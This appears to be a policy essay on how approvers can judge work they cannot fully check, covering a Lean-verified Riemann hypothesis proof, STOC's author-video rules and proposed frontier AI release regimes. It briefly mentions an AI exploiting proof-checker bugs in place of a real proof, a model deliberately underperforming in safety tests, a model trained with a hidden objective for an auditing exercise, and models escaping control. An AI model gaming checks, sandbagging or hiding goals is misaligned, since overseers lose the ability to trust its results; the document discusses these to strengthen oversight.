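### A proof that nobody has to read

In mathematics, an approver can sometimes avoid judging the work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at a line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. Lean's users certified the proof the next day.

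Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they checked:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem at the end of the proof is exactly that statement.
4. Independent checking programs accept every step.

Computers did the last three, but the first needs people, because a program can confirm that a proof establishes a statement but can't confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A straightforward way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

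A person needs to read only about twenty lines to trust the Riemann hypothesis and the related results that Alpöge proved with it, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*. Under the hypothesis, wherever a certain function, zeta, equals zero, the real part of its input is ½, apart from some known exceptions. The formal statement had been in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, since well before the proof, and experts had examined it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. Zeta has no value at 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere, and an early version of the statement did not exclude that point. Two other mathematicians noticed the omission, according to *The Twenty Lines*. It did no harm because the value Lean assigns happens to be about −0.977, but if that value had been 0, the formal statement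 would have been false.

The remaining worry is that the checker itself may have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026 and exposed several in Lean's own checker and in others. Some people feared that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so unasked. He built a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. It accepted Alpöge's proof, as did Lean's official checker and several by other people in different programming languages. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also confirms that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which would be a concern if they were the only checks, but dozens of people compiled the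 proof themselves.

This is far stronger than anything the magistrates or ethics boards have. The approver does not have to trust the applicant or understand the argument, and the applicant cannot gain by making the proof longer or more obscure. But it depends on a short, precise statement of what counts as success, and even mathematics does not always have one. The statement of a recent computer-checked classification of finite simple groups rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a public registry of Lean-verified results to help people who could not make these checks themselves.

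Most approvals have no such statement to check against. "The search is reasonable" and "the risk to participants is worth taking" are judgements about people's interests, and no set of axioms settles them. Many approvals also depend on facts outside the computer. A program can verify that a command deletes a particular branch of code, but not that the user meant that branch or that a colleague no longer needs it. MCAS could have met a formal specification and still crashed two aircraft if the specification relied on pilots responding within four seconds.

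A machine can still handle parts of a decision. The rule "Write only inside this folder" is precise enough for a sandbox to enforce, which is why 9,280 of OpenAI's 10,000 actions needed no approval. A judge could likewise require software that deletes bystanders' data after 48 hours, and an expert could test whether it does, but the judge would still have to decide whether 48 hours was too long.

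### Making authors explain their work

Checking that a proof is correct does not show that it matters, or that its authors understand it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has changed its rules for 2027 out of concern about authors' understanding. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the results, and then cannot answer basic questions when they present them. Submissions must now be public and name their authors, who may submit no more than five. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it.

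Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the main ideas, the difficulties and how the proof overcomes them. AI may help with the slides but cannot give the talk. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

Owsley used much the same test in Texas when he refused applicants who could not explain their own device. It takes the approver little effort and leaves the work to the applicant. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years. If every submission had a video and the 99 committee members split the viewing so that each video was watched once, each member would spend between five and nine hours watching. But the video tests the author more than the paper. A fluent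 speaker can explain a wrong proof, and a reviewer may reject a correct one because its author speaks badly.

The test would work less well on an AI agent. A person who doesn't understand a proof will usually struggle to talk about it for twenty minutes, whereas a language model can produce a fluent explanation of almost anything. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on overeager actions when it received the agent's commands, messages and action results than when it received the commands alone. An agent's explanation is more useful when it points to something the approver can check, such as a test that anyone can rerun.

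STOC's committee calls its rules experiments, and plans to keep the ones that work. It will tell authors its decisions on 1 February 2027.

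## Who would approve the release of advanced AI models

The committee of STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, can reject a paper because its author explains it badly, but no US federal law requires an AI company to explain a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to anyone who could refuse its release. The companies decide for themselves whether to release their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for making that decision, and the 2025 versions compare as follows.

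| Framework | Who decides | What they receive | If someone objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | The chief executive or a delegate | Advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews reports on dangerous capabilities and safeguards | The board can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, with comments from experts inside and outside the company | Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously |
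| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | An internal governance body | A safety case, for models that reach a level of capability the company considers dangerous | Not stated |

None of these versions requires the person who signs to have a technical qualification. A chief executive, who has a commercial reason to sign, may therefore rely on the word of trusted engineers, as the chief engineer of the 737 MAX did. OpenAI's experts only advise, and the first version of its framework, from December 2023, let the company's leaders decide without them, so they could not hold up a release by failing to answer. Anthropic's policy had no rule for disagreement between its two approvers. A board can overrule the decision only if it learns of an objection in time.

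The companies can also rewrite these documents when they like. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow" (ARI, 2026). They asked for government standards and compulsory independent audits.

### What governments can already do

California requires a developer to publish a report on a frontier model's capabilities and risks before releasing it, but nobody has to approve the report. According to Brookings, the developer must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The state can fine developers up to $1 million per violation.

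President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. The White House has also gone further than voluntary reviews. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu mentions "recent White House clampdowns" on advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The administration thus already acts as an approver in some cases, though no statute sets out what it must consider or how quickly it must answer.

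In the European Union, companies can release a model without prior approval, and it can stay on the market unless the European Commission intervenes. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Its AI Office can evaluate a model if the provider's documents are not enough to show whether it complies, or if the office suspects a risk of large-scale harm. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it. It can then require changes, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

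### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
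|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Stage | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval | Government safety standards |
| Who tests the models | Licensed private organisations | Private organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

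The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, details how such a system might work. The strictest duties would fall on developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed evaluator, which could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. At least every six months, the evaluator would report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, making it harder for the developer to soften the findings before the regulator sees them.

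The evaluator would have to judge whether, with the developer's precautions in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. Ethics boards weigh risks and benefits in a similar way for drug trials, and many of their chairs do not feel very prepared to do so.

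If the evaluator concludes that a catastrophe is imminent, the procedure in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) is as follows:

1. The evaluator refers the model to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can restrict or suspend the model on a preliminary determination, for up to 45 days.
3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
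4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

The developer may carry on by default if the evaluator refers nothing, the Secretary does not respond or an order runs out. The formula for choosing a default gives a rough idea of when a suspension is worthwhile. A developer that earns $5 billion in three years takes in about $208 million in 45 days. If a 45-day suspension cost it all of that revenue but prevented an incident that would cost $1 billion, the suspension would be worthwhile when the chance of the incident exceeded about 17%. For a $20 billion incident, the threshold would be about 1%. This calculation leaves out users' losses, but it probably overstates the company's, since its older models would keep earning money. In practice, estimating the chance of an incident is harder than doing the calculation.

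The July bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A high threshold can therefore reduce the government's power as well as add to it. The same issue arose over a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October. The government could block a release that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that this arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

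Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally, as well as before release. If they tested it only before release, the company's staff might already be using it to write code or do research. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a given level of human oversight (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

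However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, while the Secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once. For over a year, the Secretary might have to decide whether to halt a model before the evaluators meant to inform that decision are in place. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. The regulator would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire an evaluator. Even if the regulator issued the first licence on the same day as the rules, the first report might arrive two years after the law passed. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty to hire an evaluator would never begin.

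Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, goes furthest in requiring approval. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called himself "far from an expert" and praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies. If a law requires approval before release, an unanswered application blocks the model unless the law also sets a deadline after which silence counts as approval.

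### What an understaffed evaluator does to a deadline

OpenAI proposed such a deadline in its plan for federal regulation. The US government's testing center would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the center did not finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would be only as strong as the center's capacity to keep up.

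Suppose that developers submit 24 models a year and that one team needs six weeks to evaluate each. Two teams can evaluate about 17 a year. With a deadline like OpenAI's, the other seven reach the public without a completed evaluation. Under strict pre-approval, they wait in a queue that grows by about seven models a year. A third team would raise capacity to about 26 models a year, enough to evaluate all 24.

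The main public evaluators have different strengths. The US evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

| Body | Money and staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | An earlier draft bill would have authorised $100 million a year | Voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Voluntary |
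| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy officials | Can require access since August 2026 |

The British institute has had the technical staff but has relied on companies' cooperation, as when it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model before the model was released in December 2024. The EU's office can require companies to give it access, but its staff also have to handle policy and much of the AI Act's enforcement.

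The American center's position has been weaker still. In June 2026 it had no funding without approval from Congress, according to Gizmodo. The $100 million a year was proposed in the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published that month. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. A developer that only just met the FRONTIER Act's top threshold would spend over $3.3 billion a year on AI development, more than thirty times what the center would have received. The center would not need to match that, because testing a model costs far less than building one, but it would have several such companies to watch.

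### Hiring experts into government

The best argument for the SAFE AI Act's approach is that government evaluators do not depend on the developer for their income. They would also see several companies' models, and could notice if one company skipped a test that its rivals run. Some could have access to secret information about weapons that a private firm lacks.

Evaluators who are independent of the developer may still face pressure from politicians. In November, PBS News carried an Associated Press report that officials at the American center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. An administration that wanted a domestic company to beat a foreign rival, or wanted to punish a company it disliked, could pressure the evaluators. Publishing their findings would make this harder, though they would often have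 to leave out the details for security reasons.

Policy Gradients proposes that Congress fund the center to develop respected testing methods, while other officials issue licences and enforce the rules. This would protect the scientists from some of the pressure, but it would leave the final decision with officials who may not understand the tests. Those officials would need the scientists' advice in a form they could question.

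### Licensing independent evaluators

Private evaluators could expand faster than a government agency if developers have to pay them, and could offer salaries closer to those at AI companies. The main objection is that the developer chooses its evaluator. A company could look for a lenient one, and an evaluator with few possible clients cannot easily afford to lose one.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act tries to counter this. Evaluators would have to disclose their funding and show their independence from the AI industry, and Congress's auditors would report on the market every year. An evaluator would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This rule would give evaluators a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps to report so many trivial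 ones that the regulator overlooks a serious one.

The industry also objects. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic of the Great American AI Act's "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements". Evaluators with access to several companies' secrets would be a tempting target for spies.

Licensing also shifts the competence gap to the regulator, who must judge whether an evaluator's methods are adequate. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on this. The regulator could also test evaluators on models with deliberately planted flaws. In a similar test in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only ask the model questions,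 failed. One failure is weak evidence, but it suggests that a regulator should test evaluators with the access they will have in practice.

### Requiring a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it and must defend it. For a claim that a model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, the argument might run like this:

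1. Amateurs who used the model in a trial did no better at the relevant tasks than amateurs who used a search engine.
2. The tasks covered the difficult steps in making a weapon.
3. The testers brought out the model's full ability, and it did not deliberately perform badly.
4. Nobody could cheaply retrain the released version to do better.

The claim fails if any of these steps fails. An approver who could not have designed the trial can still ask who chose the tasks, or what the testers did to rule out deliberate underperformance. The developer has to do most of the work. If the claim turns out to be wrong, a later reviewer can see which assumption was false. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

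A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but in his official 2009 review Charles Haddon-Cave found it full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". An AI developer has the same reason to argue towards a conclusion it has already reached. The approver therefore still needs expert evaluators who can rerun the tests and look for evidence the developer left out.

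### Whether approval would only cause delay

Opponents of pre-approval can argue that it would hold back useful systems without improving the decision. A regulator that understands less than the developer will either approve whatever it receives or refuse out of caution, and both take time. A late release does harm when the model could help doctors or find security flaws before attackers do. Some earlier cases support this argument. David Bishop's signature on the geofence warrant delayed the police only briefly, but it added almost no scrutiny.

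A delay is useful if someone uses it to run tests that the developer would not have run, or would not have published. Without evaluators, a pre-approval requirement mostly just makes developers wait. It could also make things worse if a company reduced its own checks because it expected the regulator to find any problems.

The case for requiring approval before release is strongest when the release cannot be undone. A company that offers a model over the internet can restrict or withdraw it, although harm may already have occurred. If the company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and no later order will recall every copy. The July bill lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, which would require a new risk assessment and a published report. The company could publish that report at the same time as the weights.
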